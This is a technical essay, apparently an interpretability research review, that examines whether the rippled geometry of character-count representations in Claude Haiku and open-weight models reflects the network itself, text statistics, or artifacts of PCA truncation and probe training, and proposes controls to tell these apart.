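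Each head thus moves the activation mostly along one direction, and mostly over its own stretch of the line. As one head's output levels off, another's begins to change, so the sum of the outputs turns from one direction to the next. Several heads are necessary because each head's output is a weighted sum of linearly transformed inputs, which limits how much curvature one head can add. The five most important heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads in layer 1 sharpen the curve that layer 0 produces.

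This is better evidence for the central claim than the toy circle or the particles. Five head outputs that are each almost one-dimensional can span only about five dimensions, so the count curve after layer 0 would be low-dimensional whether or not anyone plotted it. The number of heads would explain this even if the network had no tendency to use few dimensions.

The evidence is weaker for the waves themselves. The output of each of these heads rises or falls along its ray and then levels off, so none of them writes a wave. A path that moves in one direction after another also resembles a short random walk, and PCA would describe it with cosines whatever the bends are for. The rays look straight in a plot of the first three principal components of the probe vectors, but that plot could miss some bending in the other dimensions.

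### Optimal for which goal?

The proof in Gurnee and colleagues' section "Rippled Representations are Optimal" is sound, but it applies to a chosen target and measure of error. The target is a narrow band around a circle, and the measure gives a squared error between 41 and 43 the same weight as one between 41 and 110. Haiku, however, was trained to predict the next token. Confusing 41 with 43 near the margin could make its predictions worse, while a faint similarity between 41 and 110 might not affect them.

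A different goal can lead to a curve with no ringing in the same number of dimensions. Take seven dimensions, enough for a constant and three pairs of waves. With equal weights, the similarity of two points is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ + 2 cos 3θ) / 7.

It falls to one half when the points are about 13 counts apart on a circle of 150, and then rings. Now reduce the weight of the faster waves:

(10 + 15 cos θ + 6 cos 2θ + cos 3θ) / 32.

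This expression equals cos⁶(θ/2), which decreases steadily to zero on the opposite side of the circle. Its peak is wider, however, and takes about 22 counts to fall to one half. A network with a limited number of dimensions can therefore avoid ringing, but only with a wider peak.

Haiku's layers are consistent with such a trade-off. When Gurnee and colleagues compared probes from layers 0 to 3, the central peak became narrower at each layer and the rings beside it became higher. A narrower peak helps the network estimate the count, but it also corresponds to a more sharply curved embedding, for which their model predicts stronger ringing. The curve also closely fits an ideal set of waves. Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, even though they don't account for the wider spacing at low counts. This fit adds little to the case, because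 the sceptic expects principal components to resemble waves anyway.

The two models of optimality also differ in whether a linear map can shift each count to the position of the next. A linear map can do this on the Fourier circle by sliding the circle along itself, but it generally cannot on the curves from the particle simulation. Some of Haiku's attention heads appear to rely on this kind of shift, so efficient packing alone does not explain the geometry that Gurnee and colleagues found.

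### What training actually produces

Even a correct proof of optimality does not show that gradient descent finds the optimum. Small networks with a known target give mixed results. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah and Batson trained a toy network on a large set of features arranged around a circle, with neighbours active together, and varied the distance over which the network had to tell positions apart. They reported an "emergent discretization", in which discrete units replaced the continuous circle. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the optimisation might have failed at the smallest distance.

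*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) compares two kinds of autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it. One kind is linear, and its optimal solution finds the same subspace as PCA. The other applies a ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero. On features with circular correlations, such as the months of the year, the two learned similar patterns of overlap in two and three dimensions. They diverged as dimensions were added, and by eight the ReLU version had a sparse pattern of interference that the linear one lacked. A ReLU can remove small negative interference without penalty, so squared error on the similarity matrix is no longer the right measure. Haiku's six dimensions fall between the three where the two were still similar and the eight where they clearly differed. Haiku is also a far larger network with a different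 task, so the comparison shows only that a nonlinear network need not follow the PCA solution.

Larger open-weight models do not all reproduce Haiku's geometry either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 3 4B, the count curve is close to a straight line in early layers, with the later positions squeezed together. A smooth spiral appears only around layers 18 to 22, much later than in Haiku. The resolution argument predicts the squeezing for a line, and the later spiral could be the remedy. But the curve's subspace affected the model's predictions more in the early layers, where the curve was still nearly straight, so a network can evidently use a count before the curve becomes a spiral.

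Todd and colleagues trained an open-weight model towards a geometry of their choice. The line-breaking error was 7.3 with an idealised helix as the target and 8.4 with an evenly spaced line. The helix did better, as the resolution argument predicts, though the line was still useful. The two targets also used different sets of directions, so the gap may not come from the shape alone. Without this training, an idealised helix captured only 18% of the variance of individual tokens in the relevant subspace, for counts from 20 to 300. This rose to 34% in the model trained towards the helix. Some of the shortfall must come from variation between tokens with the same count, which averaging would remove. The rest suggests that a better curve was possible than the one ordinary training produced.

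## The case that the waves are inherited from the statistics of text

A third view is that the waves really are in the network's vectors but come from how people write about ordered things. They could then appear without any shortage of dimensions, and they need not serve any computation. For example, people mention January more often near February than near July, so a network that learns which words go together will give January and February similar vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) develop this view for the months, historical years and the US states in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

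### From word pairs to waves

Their mathematics concerns word embedding models, which are much simpler than transformers. Such a model gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their overall frequencies. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this as

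M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero for unrelated words, positive for words that tend to appear together, and always between −2 and 2. Training a standard embedding model is approximately the same as looking for vectors whose inner products come as close as possible to M. With enough dimensions, the similarity matrix of the twelve month vectors is therefore more or less a table of how often the month names appear together.

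The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the association between two words depends only on the distance between their values:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(distance between i and j).

January and March should then appear together as often as June and August, after adjusting for how common each name is. M is then constant along its diagonals, so its eigenvectors are waves, for the reason already given for Toeplitz matrices.

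In Wikipedia, the association between months, and between years, falls roughly exponentially with distance, as e^(−m/ℓ) for a gap m and a decay length ℓ. This function makes the problem exactly solvable in the limit of many closely spaced values. Up to a constant factor, it is the inverse of the operator 1 − ℓ² d²/dx², whose eigenfunctions are sinusoids. The variance along a wave that advances by ω radians per unit of distance is proportional to

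1 / (1 + ℓ²ω²),

so slow waves come first. A random walk gives 1/ω² by nearly the same argument.

For a closed cycle such as the year, the waves are the same sine and cosine pairs as in the toy circle. The second pair completes two cycles a year, and adding one of its coordinates bends the circle of months into a saddle.

An open range such as a span of years has no such pairs. If ℓ is half the range, the first four components complete about 1.3, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.0 half-cycles, and their variances have the ratio 1 : 0.43 : 0.20 : 0.12. As ℓ grows, these numbers of half-cycles approach 1, 2, 3 and 4, as in the random walk. Karkada and colleagues identify the ripples in Haiku's count curve with the later, faster waves in this series.

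### How well the predictions match

To test this, they built embeddings from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They estimated ℓ from the word statistics and then drew the predicted curves, so the shape of the vectors was a real test of the prediction. The months form the predicted loop, and the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve whose components trace the predicted Lissajous figures when plotted in pairs. The waves' frequencies and relative sizes match the predictions, but their absolute sizes usually do not, because M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and a matrix of inner products cannot have negative eigenvalues.

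Text statistics also explain departures from the curves. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia's many articles about them break the symmetry between years. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb.

The same shapes appear in Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, on prompts such as "In the year 1776". Gemma's similarity matrix for years also has extra bright bands away from the diagonal, because Gemma processes a year digit by digit and years that end in the same digits get similar vectors. These bands can be mistaken for ringing.

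Karkada and colleagues mostly show the agreement in plots. Storan, Tolias and Miolane measure it for the months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), using a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average association for pairs of months the same distance apart accounts for 87% of the variation between pairs, so translation symmetry is a good approximation. The first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96 per month, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

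The evidence is weaker for transformers, where the theorems do not strictly apply. Storan and colleagues examined the activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, for 188 stars and constellations. They found spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere, roughly in order from slow to fast. But to predict this pattern they used the similarities between the activations in place of M, so the result does not show whether those similarities came from text.

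They looked for that link separately in four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words. Word pairs in the guides gave a much rougher version of the same sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled positions. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind was enough to match the model. However, they had chosen the four guides from 24 astronomy books because word pairs in them followed positions in the sky, so some agreement was likely from the start.

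### What the account shares with the other two

A sceptic could accept nearly everything so far and still argue that the waves are an artifact of projection. When there are as many dimensions as words, the theory implies only that the similarity between two words' vectors depends on the distance between the words. Text statistics explain where that similarity comes from, and the waves then appear when an analyst selects the months and applies PCA, as phantom oscillations do.

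A network with fewer dimensions than words keeps only the largest eigenvectors of M for the whole vocabulary, rather than just the months. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also vary with the season. If enough of them do, some of the largest eigenvectors are annual waves across all the seasonal words, and training stores those waves directly.

In an experiment that supports this, Karkada and colleagues edited M so that month names appeared together no more often than chance, then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because their links to other seasonal words remained. A small matrix with only the months and ten seasonal words also gave a circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The edit changes at most 144 entries of M, and the seasonal eigenvectors depend on far more. In this setting, the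 waves in the months' vectors cannot come from how often month names appear together.

This resembles the capacity argument because in both, the network itself discards the small components. Here, though, it keeps the slow waves because many words share them, whether or not the result separates neighbouring values well.

Whether the waves require a shortage of dimensions depends on what the network is trained to do. Embedding models are trained to reproduce the similarities in M, so with unlimited dimensions they reproduce them in full and the waves remain. The autoencoders in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* are trained only to reconstruct their input. One of them used 1,000 dimensions to encode which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, and it also arranged the months in a circle. Words that occur together can help to reconstruct each other, as "December" does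 for "Christmas". But in the earlier comparison of linear and ReLU autoencoders on 12 cyclically related features, the circle disappeared once the autoencoders had 12 dimensions, because they could then give each feature its own direction. So if a network isn't directly trained to reproduce similarities, correlations in the data may shape its vectors only when it has fewer dimensions than features.

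Inherited waves can still be useful. In the embeddings of years, a linear readout of the date becomes more accurate with each wave it can use. Karkada and colleagues expect models to exploit this geometry, but claim it would arise even if they didn't. Their account explains ripple better than ringing, because an exponential decay never rebounds.

### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley approach the same curves from the vectors instead of the text. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, they treat a concept such as "year" as a set of values with a distance d between any two of them. They then suppose that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth decreasing function g of d². For vectors of length one, this makes the distance between two neighbouring points on the curve approximately

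√(−2g′(0)) · d.

The factor in front of d is the same everywhere, so the length of any section of the curve is proportional to the range of values it covers, however much the curve bends. Researchers can therefore test the idea without straightening the curve or explaining its ripples.

For the 365 dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 by placing each year at log(2019 − year), since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. They chose this scale after an evenly spaced scale had failed, so the good fit is suggestive but wasn't predicted. For the text embeddings, distances matched only after they projected onto the first few principal components, and they doubt that the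 discarded components were just noise.

On the statistical account, translation symmetry may therefore hold on one scale and fail on another. If GPT-2 spaces the years logarithmically, its waves should be regular on a logarithmic scale but stretched or squeezed when plotted against the calendar year.

The two theories also make different predictions about close neighbours. With an exponential, the squared distance between two vectors is proportional to the gap, as in a random walk, so halving the gap divides the distance by only about 1.4, whereas with a smooth function of d² it halves the distance. Months and years are too coarse to distinguish the two clearly, but a smoother function makes the variance of the waves fall faster, so the first few hold more of it.

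Modell and colleagues also suggest that the bending is useful to the network. A linear readout from an arc can recover the value itself, and a curve that bends through more dimensions also allows linear readouts of the value's square, cube and so on. Since each layer relies heavily on linear operations, the extra curvature would let later layers use more functions of the value.

### Can a character count inherit its waves?

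Karkada and colleagues cite Haiku's line-breaking as one of the patterns their principle explains, but they tested the principle on months, dates, years and states. The derivation needs a vector for each value and a frequency with which two values appear together. Unlike "March", a character count of 42 has neither, because almost any word can end 42 characters into a line, and Haiku works out the count by adding up token lengths.

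The seasonal experiment suggests a way round this. Months don't have to appear together as long as a hidden variable, the time of year, affects many other words. Position in the line could be a similar hidden variable. Near the margin only short words fit, and indentation or a bullet point marks the start of a line. In the middle of a line of wrapped prose, though, position has very little effect on which words appear, so word statistics would hardly distinguish a count of 40 from a count of 60. Even where position does have an effect, the theory gives each word a single vector based on where it typically occurs, rather than a different vector at each position.

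Alternatively, the things that appear together could be the counts themselves. Nearby tokens on a line have similar counts, so counts 40 and 45 often occur within a few tokens of each other. Karkada and colleagues suggest something similar for the brain's grid cells, which could acquire their wave-like firing from predicting an animal's next location. But a line break resets the count. In text with 50-character lines, a count of 48 often comes just before a count of 3, so if this explanation is right, the model should represent the end of a line similarly to the start of the next. Haiku's ten character-count features show no sign of this, since each is active over a single range of counts.

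The most plausible repair is that neighbouring counts have similar vectors because they call for similar predictions about the next newline. This may well be true, but the theory then loses its main advantage, which is that one can measure ℓ in a corpus and predict the curve before looking at any activations. Without such a prediction, the theory adds little to the sceptic's account.

An exponential also fits Haiku's figures rather poorly. If the similarity between evenly spaced values decays exponentially, the first six components hold 86% of the variance when the decay length is half the window, and never more than the 91% they hold for a random walk. In Haiku they hold 95%. The similarity between nearby counts may therefore be smoother than an exponential, closer to what Modell and colleagues assume, although the widening of Haiku's features and the averaging over tokens could also raise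 Haiku's percentage.

Computed values need not follow the statistics of the words around them. Todd and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model, answers questions such as which month comes four months after June. Word statistics give the months a cycle of twelve, but Feucht and others had earlier found that the model adds 6 (for June) and 4 using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. When Todd and colleagues trained the model to answer more accurately, the R² of the fit to these decimal waves rose by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. Llama may have acquired the decimal waves from the way people write numbers, so text statistics could still be their source. But the twelve-month circle in the word vectors would have been a poor guide to the waves the model uses for the sum. Haiku's character count is also a sum,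 so word statistics may be a poor guide to its waves too.

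## Do the ripples remain when nothing is projected away?

We would expect waves in the coordinates of a count curve under all three accounts, so plotting the coordinates cannot distinguish between them. A more informative test is to keep every dimension of the averages and measure the similarity of each pair of counts by their inner product. If similarity falls as the gap between two counts grows and then stays low, any ringing in the truncated vectors came from the truncation. If it falls and then rises again at a longer gap, the rebound was in the activations before PCA.

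### A narrow band and a smooth one

Two artificial codes show why a rebound is better evidence than a wave. Each has 150 unit vectors around a circle, and the similarity s(m) of two vectors depends only on the gap m between them. The principal components are again exact sine and cosine pairs. The two waves with k cycles share the eigenvalue λₖ, given by the earlier formula with ω = 2πk/150. The eigenvalues add up to 150. Centring removes λ₀, which belongs to the part that all the vectors share. The six leading components are the pairs with one, two and three cycles.

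In the first code, similarity falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 15 counts and is zero beyond that. Here λ₀ is 15, and the next three eigenvalues are 14.5, 13.1 and 11.1. The six components hold

2 × (14.5 + 13.1 + 11.1) / (150 − 15) ≈ 57%

of the variance. The full vectors have no rebound, because similarity is zero at every gap from 15 upwards. When an analyst centres the vectors and keeps only six components, the cosine falls to −0.40 at a gap of 32, climbs to −0.05 at a gap of about 53, and falls again to −0.32 on the opposite side of the circle. Truncation has produced all of this ringing.

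In the second code, similarity follows a Gaussian curve with a spread of 15 counts, s(m) = exp(−m²/450). λ₀ is 37.6, the next three eigenvalues are 30.9, 17.1 and 6.4, and six components account for about 97% of the variance. The coordinates are the same waves as before, with one, two and three cycles, but the full similarity falls steadily round to the opposite side. Even the cosine between truncated vectors barely ripples, rising only from −0.34 to −0.32 before falling again.

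An analyst who plotted only the coordinates would see sines and cosines in both cases and could not tell that neither code has ringing. The Wikipedia embeddings of Karkada and colleagues are a real example, in which a similarity that simply decays produces clean Lissajous curves. A pattern that reverses from one value to the next is harder to explain by smoothness. *From Neurons to Neutrons* contrasts phantom oscillations with the split between even and odd proton numbers in its nuclear-physics embeddings. If that split also holds in the full vectors, similarity can rebound, with numbers two apart more alike than numbers one apart.

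### What centring does by itself

On a circle, centring lowers every inner product by the same amount. With the narrow band, each vector has an average similarity of 0.1 to the whole set, so the cosine at long distances becomes

(0 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ −0.11.

For the Gaussian code, the cosine levels off near −0.33. It has this value at every gap from 15 to 75, so there is no rebound.

Real counts lie on an open window, where the effect of centring is less simple. The ends of the curve are usually further from the overall mean than the middle is, so the centred vectors differ in length. Cosines divide by those lengths, so a cosine can rise even while the inner product falls. In a random walk with no dimensions projected away, the centred inner product between the first point and a later one falls all the way to the end of the walk, but the cosine falls to −0.61 about three quarters of the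 way along and then rises to −0.50.

So cosines can rebound slightly even without truncation or ringing in the inner products. This false rebound is fairly easy to recognise. Its low point stays near the same place in the window whichever early point the comparison starts from, so it forms a patch near the edge of the similarity matrix, whereas true ringing forms stripes parallel to the diagonal. The false rebound also stays below zero, and it disappears when the researcher uses inner products instead of cosines.

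### The rings in Haiku

In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the cosine similarities between average activations, between probe weights, and between feature decoders (the directions the dictionary adds together to rebuild an activation). In all three, similarity turns negative as the gap between two counts grows, then turns positive again.

Truncation could explain a return to positive values in stripes beside the diagonal, as the rank-5 circle discussed earlier shows, but centring alone would not. It therefore matters which vectors were used to compute the cosines. Gurnee and colleagues label the relevant heatmap as showing "mean activation vectors", but they do not state whether they centred these averages or first projected them into the six-dimensional subspace.

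The team probably centred the averages. Averages of the residual stream usually share a large common part, which would push the raw cosines upwards and leave few negative. In a separate analysis near the end of the model, the same team mentions setting the mean of the data to zero. However, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) gives a reason to be cautious about inferring centring from the negative values. In language models of that period, a handful of dimensions pushed the cosines of random words towards 1 in later layers, but no small set of dimensions dominated in earlier layers. Haiku's averages come from layer 2, where the common part may be modest.

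The uncertainty about centring only slightly weakens the case for ringing, because adding the same vector to every average cannot turn a flat stretch of inner products into stripes parallel to the diagonal. Whether the team projected the vectors matters more, but the published share of variance limits how much difference projection could have made.

### How much can 5% of the variance hide?

Let x(i) be the centred average for count i. Split it into p(i), the part inside the six leading components, and r(i), the part that truncation discards. The two parts are perpendicular, so

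x(i)·x(j) = p(i)·p(j) + r(i)·r(j).

The absolute value of the last term is at most the product of the lengths of r(i) and r(j). Averaged over all pairs of counts, this product equals the square of the mean length of r, which cannot exceed the mean squared length of r. In Haiku, six components hold 95% of the variance, so the discarded part can change the inner products, on average over all pairs, by at most 5% of the mean squared length of the averages.

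This limit applies to the average pair. An individual pair could change by more if most of the discarded variance belonged to a few counts. For all pairs at a single gap m in a window of n counts, the average change is at most

5% × n / (n − m),

which is 6.25% at a gap of 30 and 7.5% at a gap of 50 in a window of 150.

Truncation can create a false rebound only by lowering the trough or raising the crest. Suppose the trough is at a gap of 30 and the crest at a gap of 50. If the crest in the six-dimensional vectors is higher than the trough by more than about 14% of the mean squared length, the full vectors must also show some rebound. This guarantee doesn't apply to the narrow band from the first example, where truncation discards 43% of the variance, enough to produce the strong false ringing described above.

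The text describes the bands in Haiku's probe responses as faint and gives no heights for the cosines between averages. So the limit does not quite prove that the averages ring before truncation, but it rules out the discarded 5% as the source of any strong ringing. Haiku's variance is about as concentrated as that of the Gaussian code, where six components create a false rebound of less than 0.02.

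If the rings are also in the full averages, we can infer something about the relative strengths of the waves. Variance that tapers off gradually, as in the Gaussian code, can give a high share to six components without any ringing. Clear ringing together with a 95% share requires several waves of similar strength, followed by much weaker ones. The extreme case would be six components of equal variance with nothing beyond them. We would expect such a sharp drop if Haiku had only a few dimensions for the count, although a similarity that rebounds for some other reason would produce the same spectrum.

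The same calculation is possible for open-weight models. T-Tech averaged activations by count at the layer where a linear probe worked best. In Llama 3.1 8B and the stronger Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models they tested, six components held 96.6% to 98.7% of the variance, so truncation could change the average pair by at most 1.3% to 3.4%. In GPT-2, which rarely predicted the line breaks correctly, six components held only 81.7%, so truncation could change the average pair by much more. T-Tech examined these curves through variance shares and PCA plots, which don't show whether the full averages ring. In the stronger models, the first three components held at least 93.9% of the variance, so the later waves are weak and any rings may be less pronounced than Haiku's.

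### Can probes make their own rings?

The probe weights are less direct evidence than the averages, because training a probe can create side bands. Consider the Gaussian code again, which has none. Add random noise with variance σ² in every direction, then fit one linear probe per count by least squares, with a target of 1 for its own count and 0 for all others. In the inner products between the averages, the wave with k cycles has a weight proportional to vₖ = λₖ/150. In the inner products between the probes, its weight is proportional to

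vₖ / (vₖ + σ²)².

The probes give slow waves less weight because the variance along them is already large, so a small weight has a large effect. Faster waves get more weight, up to the point where they are as weak as the noise. The extra weight on fast waves makes each probe more selective, but it also makes the probes ring.

With enough noise to cause a typical error of five counts, the cosine between two probes falls to −0.33 at a gap of 28, then rises to −0.11 at a gap of 52. With less noise and a typical error of 1.5 counts, it falls to −0.62 at a gap of about 18, then rises to +0.24 at a gap of 36. Both sets of probes read the same 150 vectors, but the similarity between the vectors themselves never rises again after it falls.

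Gurnee and colleagues used logistic regression, which is less prone to this. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions and at all counts, the ideal logistic weights are proportional to the centred averages, so the weights ring only if the averages do. But when some directions are noisier than others, the classifier gives those directions less weight. For example, if slow changes in topic or sentence structure add noise along the slow waves, the classifier gives more weight to the fast waves, and side bands can appear.

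There is a hint of this in Haiku, where six components hold 95% of the variance of the averages but only 82% of the variance of the probe weights. In the least-squares example with a five-count error, the share falls by a similar amount, from 97% to 87%. But ordinary estimation error in 150 separately weighted probes could also explain the difference in Haiku. In addition, the published averages come from layer 2, while the five-character error is for probes trained after layer 1.

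The problem is more serious for the evidence that ringing grows from layer 0 to layer 3, because it comes only from probes. Gurnee and colleagues took the probes for counts 30, 60, 90 and 120 and plotted the cosine of each with all the other probes. They interpret the growing rings as a sign that the count curve bends more sharply at each layer.

That may be right, since attention heads in layer 1 improve the estimate from layer 0. But in the least-squares example, reducing the noise narrows the peak and raises the rings without changing the curve. Logistic probes could show the same trend if the later layers reduce some kinds of noise more than others. A plot of the average activations from the same four layers would distinguish a more sharply bent curve from a cleaner signal. The rings that Gurnee and colleagues found for table rows and columns need the same check, because those plots also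 use probes.

The feature decoders avoid several of these difficulties. Dictionary learning uses no count labels, and computing the cosines between decoders requires neither averaging by count nor PCA. Gurnee and colleagues found similar feature ranges and ringing in dictionaries of three sizes, so the pattern does not depend on one particular dictionary. They chose the ten features by how their activity varied with the count, not by decoder direction, so the selection also seems harmless here.

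Still, the decoders are not wholly independent of the count curve. They probably lie close to it, since the curve rebuilt from the ten features closely follows the averages. Ten vectors also sample the curve coarsely, and dictionaries commonly include a constant term that absorbs the average activation, much as centring does. Even so, positive cosines between features for well-separated counts are the best published evidence that the rings are in the network's full space, though they would be stronger evidence if their heights were reported.

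### What averaging hides

Averaging could also produce a smooth curve that single tokens barely follow. In Llama 3.1 8B, Todd and colleagues found that three components captured 96.8% of the variance of the averages for counts from 1 to 150. For individual tokens with counts from 20 to 150, an idealised helix captured only 69% of the variance in its three dimensions. A clean PCA plot of averages is therefore weak evidence that a typical token lies close to the curve.

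Noise of this kind does not create ringing, though. Suppose a token's activation is the average for its count plus zero-mean noise that is independent between tokens. Then the inner product of two different tokens' activations, averaged over many such pairs, equals the inner product of the averages for their counts. If the averages ring, so do the single tokens on average, but with smaller cosines because noise makes the vectors longer. A later layer may have to find the ringing among much larger variations, but that concerns how the network reads the count.

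Errors in the network's own estimate of the count have a different effect. They mix neighbouring counts in each average, which smooths the similarity between averages. If the errors are symmetric and large ones are rarer than small ones, this smoothing can only weaken existing ringing and cannot turn a steady decline into a rebound.

It can, however, make the curve look lower-dimensional than it is. An error with a spread of five characters reduces the variance of a 50-character wave to about 67% of its original value, and that of a 25-character wave to about 21%. In the narrow band from the first example, it raises the share of the six leading components from 57% to about 81%. That is still well below 95%, so errors of this size would not make that band look like Haiku's curve. Even so, the 5% limit applies only to Haiku's averages, and the activations for single tokens may use more dimensions.

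### Controls that would settle it

The most direct control is to plot the average similarity at each gap while adding principal components one pair at a time, from six up to the full residual stream. Ripples caused by truncation shrink as the discarded components return, while ripples present in the activations settle at a fixed height. The plot should show both inner products and cosines, with and without centring, so that uneven vector lengths and a shared mean aren't mistaken for structure. In later layers, it would also help to repeat the measurement without the few dimensions that have the largest values, since *All Bark and No Bite* found that such dimensions can almost completely determine a cosine.

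To deal with sampling noise, a researcher can split the documents into two halves, compute the averages separately, and take inner products only between the halves. Random variation in one half is unrelated to that in the other, so it cancels on average and leaves the structure that belongs to the count. This cancellation also covers the variation that neighbouring counts share because they come from the same lines.

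Haiku's averages also need a control for line width. The test text has 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. A count of 10 occurs at every width, but a count of 148 occurs only in lines wrapped at 150, so the averages differ in their mixture of widths as well as in the count. Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond to the same range of counts but respond more strongly in long lines or close to the margin, so the mixture could affect the curve. Separate averages for each width would show whether the rings stay at the same gaps. T-Tech avoided the mixture by wrapping everything at 150 characters, but at a single width the effect of the count can't be separated from the effect of the characters remaining.

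To test whether training produces the rings in the probes, one could combine real variation from the model with an artificial code that has no ringing. This would involve taking the residuals of individual tokens after subtracting their averages, adding them to vectors whose similarity declines steadily, and training the same 150-way classifier on the result. Any rings in these probes would come from the training. Outsiders cannot do this with Haiku because its weights are closed, but T-Tech has published code that computes the averages for several open models.

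## Do the wavelengths follow the range analysed?

A second test is to change the window, leave the model and the text alone, and see whether the wavelengths change. If the sceptics are right, the wavelengths are fractions of the window, so doubling the window from 150 to 300 characters should double the third component's wavelength from 100 to 200. A 60-character wave that the network used in a computation would stay at 60 characters whatever the window's length.

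The published count curve for Haiku covers a single range, from 1 to 150. T-Tech's replication in open-weight models also used a single range, but it reports a fitted period for each of several curves. We can compare these periods with those that smoothness alone would produce.

### Fitted periods in open models

T-Tech took 1,000 web documents without newlines and wrapped them at 150 characters. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count, then applied PCA to the averages from the layer where the probe did best.

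To measure rotation, they plotted the averages on the first two components, recorded each point's angle about the origin, and fitted a straight line to the angles. If the line rises by ω degrees per character, the period is 360/ω characters. T-Tech gives the unit as tokens, but the positions are character counts. The last row of the table gives the result of the same procedure for an artificial curve, a plain arch.

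| Curve | Layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Average turn per character | Steps in the main direction | Fitted period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% | 1.94° | 99% | 154.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% | 1.90° | 98% | 154.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% | 1.76° | 80% | 155.1 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% | 1.82° | 58% | 177.1 |
| Plain arch | – | – | – | 1.81° | 100% | 170 |

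T-Tech gives no rotation figures for the other three models, Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M and Gemma 3 4B. Their best probes reached an R² of 0.74, 0.72 and 0.49, respectively, and three components held between 95.4% and 98.2% of the variance. Of all seven models, Gemma 3 4B had the largest share of variance in three components, but its probe was one of the weakest. The curve of averages can therefore be compact even when the count is hard to read from single tokens.

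GPT-2 is a useful contrast because it can barely do the task. The four GPT-2 sizes correctly predicted 12% to 20% of newlines, while Pythia 410M, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64%. T-Tech suspects the training data explain the difference. GPT-2's fitted period means little because its angle moved backwards in about two out of five steps.

The other three periods, from models made by different companies, are all about 155 characters. That is close to the length of the analyst's window, 150 characters, and an arch with no rotation in it gives nearly the same figures. T-Tech points out that the period also matches the length of the wrapped lines, and relates the measurement to earlier work in which networks add numbers by rotating them around a circle.

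### What a plain arch gives

The arch's two coordinates are a half-cycle and a full cycle of equal size, cos θ and cos 2θ, where θ runs from 0 to 180 degrees over the window. The curve's angle about the origin is 45 degrees at the starting point (1, 1), −90 degrees at the halfway point (0, −1) and −225 degrees at the endpoint (−1, 1). The angle changes by 270 degrees in total without reversing. Over the 149 steps between 150 counts, that averages 1.81 degrees per step, which is between the values for Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

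The average turn depends only on the first and last angles. The fitted period depends on all of them, and near the two ends of the arch the angle hardly changes. A straight line fitted to all the angles is therefore steeper than the average turn. Its slope is 2.12 degrees per character, and

360 / 2.12 ≈ 170.

The straight line fits the arch with an R² of 0.987, compared with 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.977 for Qwen3 8B. A good linear fit to the angles is therefore not evidence of steady rotation.

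Comparing the two measurements is more informative. A curve turning steadily with a period of 154.7 characters would turn 360/154.7, or 2.33, degrees per character, but Llama's curve averages only 1.94. Over the whole window, its angle sweeps about 289 degrees, closer to the arch's 270 than to the 347 of a steady rotation. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 have the same mismatch. All three curves slow down towards the ends, as an arch does.

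The remaining difference from the arch is real, though. PCA puts the component with more variance first, so the full cycle can be smaller than the half-cycle but not larger, and making it smaller reduces the sweep and lengthens the fitted period. With the proportions of a random walk, where the second component is half the size of the first, the sweep falls to 233 degrees and the period rises to about 184. An arch made of exact cosines therefore cannot give a sweep of 289 degrees or a period of 155.

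A smooth band of similarity does not close the gap either. Suppose similarity falls off with distance as a Gaussian with a spread of 30 characters, in an open window of 150 characters. Three components then capture about 94% of the variance, much as in Gemma 2. The angle sweeps about 275 degrees, and the fitted period is still close to 170 characters.

Something must therefore bend the ends of Llama's curve further inwards than evenly spaced counts with smooth similarity would. The first few counts come straight after a newline, and the last few come shortly before another, because T-Tech wrapped every line at 150. Closeness to either newline could move the end points in the plot. The models may also space the counts unevenly, which would shift the origin from which T-Tech measured the angles. None of these explanations requires a wave with a period of its own, but a single window cannot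 rule out such a wave.

Haiku's curve has a similar ambiguity. The Fourier fit by Gurnee and colleagues came within 10% of PCA. If they used the standard transform of 150 values, the waves had periods of 150, 75, 50 characters and so on, all fractions of the window. With only one or two such waves, a random walk would fall about 15 percentage points short of PCA, because its first component is a half-cycle, which a wave with whole cycles matches poorly. On that assumption, Haiku's curve would be somewhat closer to a closed loop than a random walk is. But the transform fixes the periods in advance, so the fit cannot show that they are characteristic of the network.

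### Periods that come from the number system

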